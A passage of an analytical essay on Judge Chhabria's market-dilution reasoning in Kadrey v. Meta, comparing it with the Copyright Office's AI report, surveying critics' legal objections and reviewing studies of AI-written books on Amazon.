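# Responses to Judge Chhabria's market-dilution reasoning in Kadrey v. Meta

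## What Chhabria wrote, and what the Copyright Office had written before him

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books without permission. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Yet he opened his opinion by writing that training of this kind is probably illegal in most cases. He reasoned that AI models can flood a market with new works that compete with the ones in their training data, even when the new works copy nothing that copyright protects. He called this harm market dilution. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress about them, had published a similar view less than seven weeks earlier.

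### Fair use and its four factors

US copyright law gives authors exclusive rights over their works, among them the right to make copies. The rights cover an author's expression, roughly the words and their arrangement, and leave ideas, facts and style free for anyone to use. They also have exceptions. A major one is fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court that hears the defence weighs four factors:

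1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (novels get stronger protection than computer code);
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The first factor turns mainly on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or a different character from the original. A parody or a searchable index of books can qualify. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important. Courts applying it consider the harm from the defendant's own copying and the harm that would result if similar copying became widespread. Only harm by substitution counts. If a parody makes people lose interest in a song, the songwriter has no claim for that loss, because nobody took the parody as a replacement.

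The copier has to prove the defence. Chhabria noted that if the defence fails, the copier can often continue by paying the owner for a licence.

### The case against Meta

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and generates new text by predicting which words come next. Books make good training material because they are long, consistent and mostly well written. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The company found that publishers generally did not hold the rights for AI training, which belonged to individual authors, and that no organisation licensed those rights collectively. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that offers books free whether or not they are in copyright.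 It later downloaded a larger collection, Anna's Archive. The downloads included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

The plaintiffs were mostly well-known fiction writers, including Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. The comedian Sarah Silverman also sued, over her memoir. Both sides asked for the fair use question to be decided by summary judgment, a ruling a judge makes without trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

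Chhabria readily found that the first factor favoured Meta. He considered the use highly transformative, despite the billions Meta expected to earn from it, because people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while Llama edits emails, translates and writes code. The second factor favoured the plaintiffs but carried little weight. The third favoured Meta even though it had copied whole books, because a whole book trains a model better than half of one. He added in a footnote that this reasoning hurts Meta under the fourth factor, because the more a model gains from the books, the better it can compete with them.

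With the first factor so strongly on Meta's side, the authors could win only by winning the fourth decisively.

### Three kinds of market harm

Chhabria considered three ways training might damage the market for a book. The simplest is direct substitution, where the model reproduces a book, or something close enough to infringe, and people read that instead of buying the original. He accepted the theory but found that the facts did not support it. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat its training data, and even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. An appeals court had earlier allowed Google to show searchers scattered snippets that could add up to 16% of a book.

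The authors put most of their effort into a different claim, that Meta should have paid to license their books for training and, by not paying, damaged the market for such licences. The two sides argued at length over whether that market existed, but Chhabria held that it made no difference. Every defendant in a fair-use case has, by definition, not paid for the disputed use. If the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner, and the reasoning would be circular. Following earlier appeals court decisions, he ruled that owners cannot count lost fees for a transformative use as market harm.

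The third was dilution, which he thought the most promising by far. He assumed that people can, or soon will, use language models to write huge amounts of text in a fraction of the time a human author needs. Some will sell that text as books, or give it away. The new books take sales from the ones in the training data, or so outnumber them in shops and online marketplaces that readers never come across them. This weakens authors' incentive to write, which copyright exists to protect.

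Meta objected that a model's output should matter only if the output itself infringes. A later work normally infringes an earlier one only if it is substantially similar to the earlier work's protected expression, and a new romance with its own plot and sentences is not. The legal scholar Matthew Sag, from whom Chhabria took the phrase "indirect substitution", had argued the same, as had law professors in an amicus brief (a filing by non-parties who want to inform the court). Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution". Buying a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one replaces one book with another, unlike deciding against a book because of a bad review.

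Meta also cited two cases in which video game companies had copied a console maker's code to make compatible products, and the courts had treated the resulting competition as legitimate. Chhabria distinguished these cases because the companies wanted only the functional parts of the code, and their products gained nothing from its creative expression. Llama, by contrast, learned from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves, and this improved its writing.

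Chhabria still had to explain why dilution had never decided a case before, and he pointed to scale. In an ordinary case, a court compares one original with one later work. If the later work is somewhat similar without being a copy, it may take a few sales from the original, which a court can tolerate because the fourth factor concerns substantial harm. Even if many people wrote such works, they would be adding competitors one at a time. A language model can produce "literally millions of secondary works". On this reasoning, similarity matters much less. It is a fair guide to how many sales one book will take from another, but a million books that each take almost nothing could together take a great deal. Earlier digital tools such as Google's book search also worked on a vast scale, but they could at most give people access to the originals and did not write new books.

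Chhabria narrowed the theory more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. He would measure market harm against a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on public-domain works might also produce saleable romances, and an author could not blame that part of the competition on the copying. He presumed that such a model would lag well behind, because the evidence suggested that training on books improves a model's creativity and its handling of long texts.

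He did not expect every author to suffer equally:

| More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|
| News and magazine articles | Memoirs and autobiographies, which people read because of who wrote them |
| Practical guides, such as gardening books | Classic novels, such as *The Catcher in the Rye* |
| Lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson | Robert Caro's biography of Johnson |
| Typical romance and spy novels | Novels by authors whom readers seek out by name |

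The division seems to depend on what readers want and whether they already know the writer. Readers of a news article mostly want clear and accurate information, and may not care who or what wrote it. Famous writers are protected because people already look for their work. Chhabria wrote that AI books would probably do little to Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He presented these points as guesses about reading habits.

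### Why the authors lost anyway

The plaintiffs had not raised market dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta filed expert evidence that Llama's release had not visibly affected their sales, they referred in passing to their own expert's description of reports of AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria found this evidence far too weak. The plaintiffs had not shown that Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books, or that the books on Amazon competed with their own, which included a comic memoir and a study of domestic violence. They also had no estimate of lost sales and no evidence of how much training on copyrighted books had worsened any dilution.

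The plaintiffs argued that Chhabria could infer the harm, as an appeals court had done when the Internet Archive lent out free digital copies of books. He replied that the court in that case had to suppose only that some readers would take a free copy over a paid one. In the case against Meta, he would have to suppose that Llama can write competing books, that people will use it to do so, that customers will buy the results instead of human-written books and these plaintiffs' books in particular, and that the copyrighted training data made a meaningful difference. He thought harm to the book market was likely and conceded that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality", but only Meta had produced evidence. He wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to trial if the plaintiffs had offered anything a jury could have used.

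The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, who in Chhabria's words "made the wrong arguments". Meta won and would have won even if dilution did not count, so his endorsement of the theory was not needed for the result. That makes it dicta, which does not bind other courts. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same district had dismissed this kind of competition as irrelevant to copyright law.

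### The Copyright Office's version

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) grew out of a public inquiry that began in August 2023 and drew more than 10,000 comments. It divides market harm into the same three categories, which it calls lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities. The passage on dilution fills about two pages. Meta, Google and the Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad access to authors' work, had told the Office that the fourth factor protects the market for the particular work copied, not for works of that type. The Office acknowledged that "this is uncharted territory" but disagreed with them. It reasoned that Section 107 refers to the "effect" of the use without limiting the kind of effect, and that the speed and scale of AI output seriously threaten to dilute markets for works like those in the training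 data.

To see how far the two accounts agree, suppose a novelist has published a moderately successful romance and a company has trained a model on it without asking her.

Both Chhabria and the Copyright Office would count the harm to an author if a model reproduced chapters of her book for anyone who asked. Their requirements are nearly the same. The Office requires that users can readily obtain the copies, and Chhabria requires that the model output a meaningful portion of the book.

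Suppose instead that the model reproduces none of the novelist's text, and she complains that the company never paid for a training licence. Chhabria would reject the claim whether or not anyone sells such licences, but for the Office that is the main question. The Office also saw the danger of circularity, so it counted only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", a test from an older appeals court decision. It then listed evidence that such markets were forming, including OpenAI's deal with the Associated Press and the $104 million that the image library Shutterstock reportedly earned from AI licensing in one year. The Office concluded that unlicensed training will count against the developer where licences are available. The novelist might still lose, because the Office thought licensing most promising for companies with large catalogues and accepted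 that there is no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing prove insurmountable.

The disagreement here is sharp, but it is more about what counts as evidence of harm than whether authors should ever be paid. Chhabria expected developers to buy licences if they lost on fair use, and called the idea that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". But he would not count the unpaid licence fees as evidence of harm.

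Suppose thousands of AI-written romances appear in the shop that sells a romance novelist's book. Chhabria and the Copyright Office would both count her lost sales as market harm. The Office used almost this example, predicting that human-written romances in the training data would sell fewer copies, and Chhabria also included the typical romance among the exposed genres. In his court, however, she would need evidence for each step, from what the model can write to what its training on copyrighted books added. The thirteen authors who sued Meta left those steps to inference. The Office was not deciding a case and did not ask for such proof.

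The Copyright Office went further than Chhabria on dilution in one respect, by counting harm from output that imitates an author's style even if it resembles no particular work. It also warned that AI songs can shrink the pool of royalties that streaming services divide among musicians. Chhabria framed dilution in terms of subject and genre, and discussed imitation of style mainly under the first factor, where he observed that copyright does not protect style. His argument is still the fuller one. He answered Meta's reliance on the video game cases, which the Office had recorded in a footnote without answering it there, and he added the comparison with a model trained on other material. He was also bolder about the overall outcome, expecting plaintiffs to win often, given better evidence, while the Office said only that some training would be fair use and some would not.

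Chhabria never cites the Office's report. He had heard argument on 1 May 2025, eight days before it came out, and the overlap between his reasoning and the report's does not show that he drew on it. The only traceable influence is that of the case on the report, which quotes Meta's court filings in *Kadrey*.

### How much authority the report carries

The Office advises Congress, and its reading of the fair-use statute does not bind courts. This report has weaker standing than most of the Office's work because it was issued as a "pre-publication version". The Office promised a final version soon and expected no substantive changes, but none had appeared by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025). The law firm Manatt, in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI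 Training*, called the format "highly unusual" but thought the report should still have "some persuasive authority" in the AI lawsuits.

Its release also became part of a constitutional dispute. On 10 May 2025, one day after publication, the White House told Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, that she was fired, SCOTUSblog recounts. She sued, and in September an appeals court voted two to one to reinstate her temporarily. Judge Florence Pan wrote that President Trump seemed to have fired her mainly because he disagreed with the AI report, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order but did not decide whether the removal was lawful, as Mount reported in *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again for permission to remove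 her while the case continues, Law360 reports in *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

In September 2026 the same administration attacked the report's reasoning in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other plaintiffs, argues in a footnote that the Register's view "does not warrant deference". It cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The department is probably right about deference, regardless of who was Register. A judge may still find the Office's reasons persuasive, but the department calls them "threadbare", mainly because the Office did not treat training and a model's later outputs as separate uses of a work.

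The department also discounts Chhabria's passage as dicta that he adopted "without the benefit of briefing". That is fair to say of the plaintiffs' filings, which barely touched the subject, but less fair to the proceedings as a whole. Chhabria cites and rejects arguments on exactly this question that the law professors made in their amicus brief and Meta made at the hearing.

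## Whether competition without copying counts as copyright harm

Most of Chhabria's critics argue that copyright law does not cover sales lost to a new book that copies nothing protected, however many sales that is. If they are right, his theory fails even if everything he predicted about AI books comes true. It would also fail if Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is right that it violates the Constitution, or if courts must judge training without considering the model's later output. Complaints about how Chhabria came to write the passage are less serious because they concern only how much weight other judges should give it.

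### What counts as a substitute

Both sides accept the Supreme Court's rule in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that only substitution counts under the fourth factor. For Chhabria, one work substitutes for another when someone buys it instead, as a reader might choose between two romance novels. His critics argue that one work substitutes for another only if it gives people the other's protected expression.

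Their best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the appeals court decision on Google's searchable index of books. Someone who needed a single date might find it in a snippet and never buy the book. The court accepted that authors would lose some sales this way but gave the losses little weight, partly because copyright doesn't protect facts. The U.S. Department of Justice extends that reasoning to genres, arguing that a reader who chooses an AI-written spy novel wanted a spy novel, and no one owns that genre.

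The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) applies the argument to music. EFF, a civil liberties nonprofit, supports Anthropic against a group of music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic*. EFF argues that a rap version of a song with the original lyrics can take a market that belongs to the songwriter, but a new song inspired by the same love story cannot, even if it satisfies the same listeners.

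Several copyright scholars agree. Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Rebecca Tushnet filed a joint brief in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a case about a legal search tool that ROSS built using Westlaw's case summaries. Tushnet (2025) wrote in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* that the professors argued that training is fair use. Sag wrote in September 2026 that they had also denied that copyright protects authors "against competition as such".

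EFF had illustrated the point in a May 2025 post that Techdirt reprinted as *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*. Suppose a company trains a model on a *Bridgerton* novel, along with millions of other works, and a customer later uses the model to write romances. EFF objected that the Office would count any resulting loss to the author, Julia Quinn, as harm from the training. EFF thought such a loss unlikely, since *Bridgerton* fans want books by a writer they love, not just any romance, and argued that the loss should not count even if it happened.

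Only that last argument would defeat the theory. Chhabria expected writers with a loyal readership to lose little, so Quinn is among the authors his theory would help least. A first-time romance writer is a harder case for EFF, because few readers have a reason to prefer her work.

The defenders' best reply is that the developer did copy the books. Substantial similarity is the test for whether a later work infringes, but a training case concerns the exact copies the developer made for training. The Justice Department accuses Chhabria of overlooking similarity. The Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open*, adds that nobody could prove that a model made of numerical weights is substantially similar to a creative work. Both objections seem to address a different claim, that the model or its output infringes. Once a developer has made exact copies, the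 question is whether fair use excuses them, and under section 107 that depends partly on the effect "upon the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". That wording doesn't require the harm to come from a similar work.

Four trade groups, the Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, STM and Authors Guild, relied on this wording in their *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), which supports the music publishers. They also cited the instruction in *Campbell* to consider the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". This helps the dilution theory because one model might add only a few books to a market that a hundred models would flood. The Justice Department accepts that courts may ask about widespread conduct, but says in a footnote that the competition must still arise from the specific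 use and involve enough similarity to the original. On that view, if competition from one model does not count as copyright harm, the same kind of competition from many models does not count either.

The trade groups care more about licensing than about dilution, perhaps because their members sell licences to AI companies. The markets they say Anthropic and other developers are harming are those for near-copies of lyrics and text, AI services that repackage existing works, and licences for training. They don't list dilution, although they quote Chhabria's warning about an endless stream of competing works.

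The statute's wording alone cannot settle the matter. Google had also made exact copies of whole books, and the appeals court still discounted sales lost to unprotected facts. The theory's defenders therefore need a reason to treat language models differently. Chhabria's reason was that Google's index would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas Llama needed good writing to produce good writing. The Association of American Publishers and its co-signers more bluntly accused developers of taking authors' works "to generate content that displaces the works so taken". This is probably the strongest argument for the theory, because it ties the competition to the copying, but human writers also learn to write from books and then compete with them.

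### Schoolchildren and scale

Judge Alsup made that comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also lead to an explosion of competing works, and that this sort of "competitive or creative displacement" is not a concern of copyright law. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, a critique by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes a similar point with a college writing class in which students read assigned novels and some later publish their own.

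Chhabria called Alsup's analogy "inapt". He said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

Chhabria answers Alsup by pointing to the number of competing books, but Alsup objects to counting this kind of loss at all. If a sale lost to a non-infringing book is not a harm under copyright law, losing a million such sales is not one either. Chhabria's argument therefore depends on each lost sale counting a little, and on courts having ignored such losses only because they were few. In that case, a million could decide a case. He cites a page of the Google decision for the idea that the law may tolerate a little competition. The Justice Department cites the same page for the idea that these losses mostly concern interests copyright does not protect. The page contains both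 ideas, and the court did not have to choose between them because Google won on either.

In a brief filed for Thomson Reuters in the *ROSS* appeal in November 2025, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argues that the market-dilution theory is not new. The signatories included both branches of the Writers Guild of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Yelp, though each reserved its own views on specific issues. The coalition cites three appeals court decisions from the 1990s, against the makers of a *Seinfeld* trivia book, a guide to *Twin Peaks* and a television episode that used an artist's poster as set decoration. It argues that in each case the owner suffered market harm even though the new product was not an identical copy of the original.

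These precedents help less than the coalition suggests. Each defendant had put the owner's material into the product, whether details of the show, its plots, or the poster itself. The cases show that market harm can include harm to the markets for spin-offs and licences, but not that it can come from a work containing none of the owner's material.

The Authors Alliance worries that the theory would also cover parody, criticism and public libraries. That fear seems overstated. Chhabria excluded the harm that a parody or a bad review does, and a library that lends a book it bought makes no new copy, so it doesn't need fair use. The group is more persuasive when it doubts that anyone could separate one model's effect on an author's sales from everything else that affects them. That would make dilution hard to prove, but it would still be legally relevant, and Chhabria asked for much the same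 proof.

### Whether courts may look past training to output

The Justice Department thinks Chhabria's most obvious mistake was to treat training and output as a single use. It relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that courts must analyse the specific use that the copyright owner says infringes. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled only on his foundation's licensing of one portrait to a magazine publisher, and expressed no view on whether Warhol could lawfully make the series.

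The department therefore concludes that training and each output are separate uses. Training "does not reveal anything to the public at all", so it cannot replace anything in the market. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article, the newspaper can challenge that output separately. EFF adds that people who write songs with Anthropic's model are third parties, so their activities are irrelevant to whether Anthropic's use was fair.

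In this strict form, the objection would defeat the market-dilution theory. An AI-written romance novel would not count as market harm in a case about training, because it is output, or in a case about output, because it copies nothing protected.

The department uses Joan Didion to illustrate the danger of treating training and writing as a single use. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and she later named him as her greatest influence. If her training and writing were a single use, the department argues, she would have been liable to Hemingway whenever she published, because her work competed with other authors' in the market for literature.

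The example is a good objection to a rule that all competition counts heavily, but a weaker one to what Chhabria wrote. The copies that would need justifying are Didion's typescripts, and competition from one human writer would be too slight to outweigh a good reason for making them. Even so, he would apparently have to say that her later books count against her a little, an odd result that he does not discuss.

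The department does not keep to its own separation of training from outputs either. It calls training transformative because the resulting model can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. It also counts the stories and songs people write with models among the public benefits of training. These are all outputs, and if training gets credit for the useful ones, it is hard to see why a court must ignore the harmful ones.

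Even leading opponents of dilution do not want to separate a model's outputs completely from the copying used to train it. Sag agrees with most of the department's filing but finds its separation of the two "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters, plots and expression. He writes that it would be artificial to claim a court could learn nothing from these stories about the copying that made them possible. Lee also accepted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) that training might not be fair use if the model routinely produces infringing output.

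Both men are talking about output that infringes. A judge could follow them, look at what a model writes, and still disregard every AI romance with its own plot and sentences. In this weaker form, the objection can no longer defeat the dilution theory without the argument about substitution.

The AI Coalition for Data Integrity reads *Warhol* very differently, arguing that courts should look at the ultimate purpose of the copying and that Chhabria and Alsup were both too quick to call training transformative. If it is right, the first factor would favour Meta less, and authors could succeed with less evidence of dilution. Chhabria required them to win decisively on the fourth factor only because the first favoured Meta so strongly.

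Some of the coalition's criticism of Chhabria is unfair. It says both judges often compared training to human learning, but Chhabria rejected that comparison. It also says both treated training as insulated from any later substitution, although his dilution passage does the opposite. *ROSS* is also an awkward case for defending the theory, because ROSS's tool returned existing judicial opinions to the same lawyers who might otherwise have paid for Westlaw, which is closer to direct substitution than to a flood of new works.

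### Lee's constitutional objection

The Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights in "their respective writings". Lee told the senators that a genre is not a writing, so no novelist can own a genre or claim harm from other people's novels in it. He also objected that dilution comes from trademark law. Dilution entered federal law only in 1995, when Congress extended the protection of famous brands. He called the copyright version "a species of mutant copyright law", borrowing a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia.

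Lee's other argument rests on the First Amendment. People use AI models to write new, lawful works, and the dilution theory makes those works the reason for declaring the model's training illegal. Lee compares this to treating true statements as defamation because the speaker used AI to compose them. He thinks such a change to copyright should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to restrictions on speech.

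The trademark point is the weakest of these. The owner of a famous brand can sue for trademark dilution even if the other product does not compete with its own, whereas Chhabria's theory is entirely about competition. His other name for the theory, indirect substitution, does not come from trademark law.

The argument about writings is stronger, but it draws a conclusion too quickly about what an author owns from what counts as harm. An author who won on dilution would win because a company copied her book. She still could not stop anyone from writing or selling romances, with or without AI. A company that trained only on licensed or public-domain books could fill the shops with romances and owe her nothing. Lee could answer that this freedom means little if most existing models become illegal. Chhabria expected developers to pay for licences and carry on, so this part of the disagreement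 depends on how practical licensing is.

The Supreme Court held in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that copyright law needs no further First Amendment review when Congress has left its "traditional contours" alone. Lee believes that dilution alters those contours. Whether it does depends on whether the fourth factor has always excluded competition from non-infringing works, which is also the issue in the dispute about substitution. A judge who sides with the critics on that issue can reject dilution without reaching the Constitution, while one who sides with Chhabria will probably doubt that he changed anything traditional. The First Amendment objection may matter most when the statutory arguments are evenly balanced, since courts often prefer a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional doubt.

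The Justice Department quotes Lee's later article, *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), on why nobody can own a genre, but it does not argue that dilution is unconstitutional.

### Dicta, novelty and the role of Congress

Lee also faults Chhabria for writing so much about a theory that did not affect the result. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over copied software code, the Supreme Court said it should decide no more than the case required because technology was changing so fast. Lee applies the same standard to Alsup, whose remarks on pirated books he considers equally unnecessary. The Justice Department similarly complained that Chhabria lacked briefing on dilution.

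Both Lee and the department emphasise Chhabria's acknowledgement that dilution had "never made a difference in a case before". Lee reads this as conceding that no court had ever recognised this kind of harm. Chhabria's words are narrower than that, and they fit his view that such harm existed in earlier cases but was too small to matter.

EFF argues that any extension of copyright should come from Congress. It relies on *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued over home video recorders. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony and warned judges against expanding copyright on their own in response to new technology. An opponent of the recorder had compared its threat to the industry to that of the Boston strangler to a woman home alone, but a large video rental market followed the ruling. EFF (2026) summarizes its position by saying that copyright "punishes infringement, not competition".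 The Justice Department agrees that elected representatives should decide on a change of this scale.

Chhabria's reply to the charge of novelty was that the Supreme Court has described fair use as a flexible doctrine that takes account of "significant changes in technology". The department itself quotes a congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act that disclaims any wish "to freeze the doctrine", but it argues that new technology changes the circumstances to which judges apply a concept, not the concept itself. That argument is reasonable, but it supports the department's position only if substitution already had the narrow meaning the department gives it.

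*Sony* also fits less well than EFF suggests. Copying a whole book already falls within the owner's exclusive rights, and the developer is asking for an exception. If judges should leave questions about new technology to Congress, they might hesitate both to count a new kind of harm and to excuse the copying.

The procedural complaints are fair, and they are good reasons for other judges to examine the passage before adopting it, but they do not show that it is wrong. A judge who has full briefing and needs to decide the question could adopt Chhabria's reasoning as part of a ruling, where it would no longer be dicta.

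## Whether AI output harms authors' markets, and what the rule would do to AI training

A judge who accepts that dilution counts as copyright harm still needs evidence that it is happening, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had almost none. Researchers have since confirmed that AI has greatly increased the number of new books on Amazon, and one study suggests that people who write and self-publish genre fiction may now earn less per book as a result. None of this research traces a loss to a particular company's model or to the copyrighted books used to train it. Warnings that the rule would harm AI development are supported by even less evidence and are mostly forecasts by its opponents.

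### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Meta's expert told the court that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales. This evidence was fairly narrow. It covered one model and thirteen authors, most of them well known, and Chhabria expected AI to hurt well-known authors least. It also measured only past sales, while the fourth fair use factor includes harm to a work's potential market. But the plaintiffs offered only press reports in response. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, once it had offered sales evidence, the plaintiffs needed evidence to contradict it.

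Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, turn the steps that Chhabria found missing into questions for future plaintiffs. The hardest is probably how much worse the harm is than it would be if developers could not copy copyrighted books. A novelist who can show that AI books are taking her readers would still have to connect those books to the defendant's model, even though the people who produced them could have used any of several models. She would then have to show that, without copyrighted training data, the model would have written worse books or fewer that sold.

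The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) turns this difficulty into an objection to the whole theory. The three technology groups filed it to support the defendants in the *Mosaic* case, a suit by authors over language models trained on their books. They point out that a model can help people write competitors to any novel, including novels it never trained on. Authors whose books nobody copied therefore have the same grievance as the plaintiffs. The groups argue that if the harm would happen either way, the copying did not cause it.

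That argument works if a court considers each book alone. Removing one novel from the training data would hardly change a large model, so copying that novel does almost no harm. The argument is much weaker if the court considers what would happen if developers could copy every novel without permission, which is closer to the Supreme Court's instruction to consider widespread conduct. Authors whose books nobody copied would still have no claim, as has always been true under copyright law.

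### Whether readers would choose AI writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also ran an experiment relevant to whether AI writing can compete with human writing. They had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Junot Díaz, a plaintiff in Kadrey. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

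In the first round, the models worked from a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts, as the human writers did. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training an existing model further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers chose the AI passage this often:

| Readers and what they judged | AI with instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
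|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The first column comes from the odds ratios the researchers report. Those ratios can make the preferences look larger than they were. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the 74% in the table.

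Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a novel.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can write short passages people like, and the models it used are now old. The researchers also question Chhabria's view that a distinctive style protects famous authors. The experiment is weaker evidence on that point, because readers compared the AI passages with other people's imitations, not with new work by the author. A reader who wants the next Junot Díaz novel may not accept an imitation, however good. The experiment also did not test whether readers would still choose the AI text if they knew AI had written it.

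The experiment also only partly answers the question of causation. Training on an author's books clearly made the imitations better. But GPT-4o had already learned from vast amounts of text before either round, and the experiment did not measure how much copyrighted books had contributed to that learning. The researchers think that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use, but that training a general-purpose model has a stronger claim to fair use.

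### What has happened to book sales

Books containing AI text are flooding the market. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran previews of about 48,000 books through an AI detector. The share in which it found AI text was close to zero in 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

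Most of these books attract few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel, using the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales, estimate that an AI book gets 61% fewer ratings than a human-written one of the same category and date. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Over the same years, the number of human-written books and the ratings they received stayed roughly level, and authors who had been publishing before language models released more books. Reimers and Waldfogel note that earlier studies of image markets, by contrast, found that AI crowded out a substantial amount of human work.

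These results count against the idea that AI is already driving human authors out of the book market. They are weaker evidence about income, since an author can publish more books and earn less from each. They are also limited evidence about traditional publishing, since the surge is mostly in Amazon ebooks and does not appear in copyright registrations for literary works.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, come closest to measuring dilution. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, checked the full text of each for AI writing, and matched the books to daily sales data from one of the five largest US publishers. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue around their launch. Their share of all sales grew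 from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The highest-earning of these books took in $643,000 in a year.

The study's most important result is that average revenue per human-written book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI text appeared latest and least. The researchers counted a book as human-written if they detected no AI text in it, and they measured its revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Because these averages exclude books with detected AI text, poor sales of those books could not have pulled them down.

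Some of the study's other figures are weaker evidence of dilution than they seem. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold, but the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so both figures start near zero. Books also tend to sell best when they are new, so revenue per title would probably have fallen as the sample aged even without AI. Human-written books held 88% of top-25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Some of that difference arises simply because human-written books make up a smaller share of the catalogue where AI books are common.

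The comparison of launch revenue is stronger, but it does not prove that AI caused the fall. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before dropping in 2025, although the number of AI books grew throughout. Fantasy may have done well because tastes changed. The researchers describe their findings as associational. Still, this is moderate evidence of dilution in one of the markets where Chhabria expected it. Reimers and Waldfogel's results are compatible with that dilution if human authors are keeping their readers overall while each new genre novel earns a little less.

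Neither study identifies which models wrote the books. Both rely on Pangram, a detector that flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages in the 2025 experiment but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The sales study used a newer version of Pangram but may still count some AI-written books as human-written.

Chakrabarty and colleagues offer only weak evidence of what the copied books contributed. They searched for phrases that appear in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 38% in the 50 top-earning human books. The models may have learned some of this language from books, but the human books contain nearly as much of it, and the researchers say their measure cannot establish copying from any particular title.

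### Earlier floods

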